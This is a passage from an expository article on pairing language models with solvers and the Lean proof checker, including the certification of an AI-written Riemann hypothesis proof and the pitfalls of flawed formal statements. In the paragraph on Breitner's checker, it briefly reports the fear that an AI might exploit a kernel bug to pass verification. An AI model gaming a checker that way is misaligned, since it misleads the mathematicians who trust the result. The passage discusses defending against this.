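The token limit probably makes the figures in the first column fall faster, because it leaves the model little room to write out a long search. Another version of the same model, trained to follow instructions, still solved 48% of the puzzles in the third row without the solver. With the solver, its accuracy rose from 6% to 42% on the largest puzzles but fell from 98% to 82% on the smallest.

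The solver makes no mistakes in deduction, so the remaining errors come from the translation, as they did when Mohsenvand attached an exact layer to a language model. The feedback can't catch all of these errors, because a mistranslated clue may still leave exactly one solution, and the solver then solves the wrong puzzle without reporting an error.

### Checking a model's proof

When the model writes the whole proof and a program only checks it, the program doesn't have to search for a proof, and the model can make mistakes as long as the program catches them. A model that gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.9 writes the whole proof correctly about once in 38,000 attempts. If the program checks every step and the model retries the ones that fail, the proof takes about 111 single-step attempts on average.

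*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its kernel is the small program that checks them. The kernel either accepts or rejects each step, so the result doesn't depend on whether the proof was written by a person or by a network that computes with real numbers.

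On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The certificate rests on four checks:

- The formal statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
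- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is identical to it.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This check matters because Lean code can compile even if it declares the theorem itself, or something just as strong, as an axiom.

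Using several checkers protects against bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some feared that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead. Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own correctness. It accepted the exported Riemann proof in a little over three minutes. Relying on con-leche's guarantee still requires trusting set theory, as most mathematicians do.

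### What still depends on the statement

No checker can determine whether a formal statement has the meaning mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a plausible but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles, but it is false, so no proof of it will compile. A more dangerous mistake is to assume a condition that nothing can satisfy, because the statement is then trivially true and Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof.

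The formal Riemann hypothesis includes a condition that guards against a counterexample as trivial as the one for Fermat. The hypothesis concerns the complex numbers s at which the zeta function is 0. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the development of the theory of this function in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. Mathlib's version states that if zeta is 0 at s, s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The usual zeta function is undefined at 1, but functions in Lean return something for every input, so Mathlib's zeta has a value there. If that value were 0 and the statement did not exclude s = 1, the formal hypothesis would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers, and a short valid proof could "refute" it.

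People can check this statement because it is one line long and rests on definitions that many experts have used. Other statements can be harder to check. Xena reports that OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture.

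The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. The author thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.
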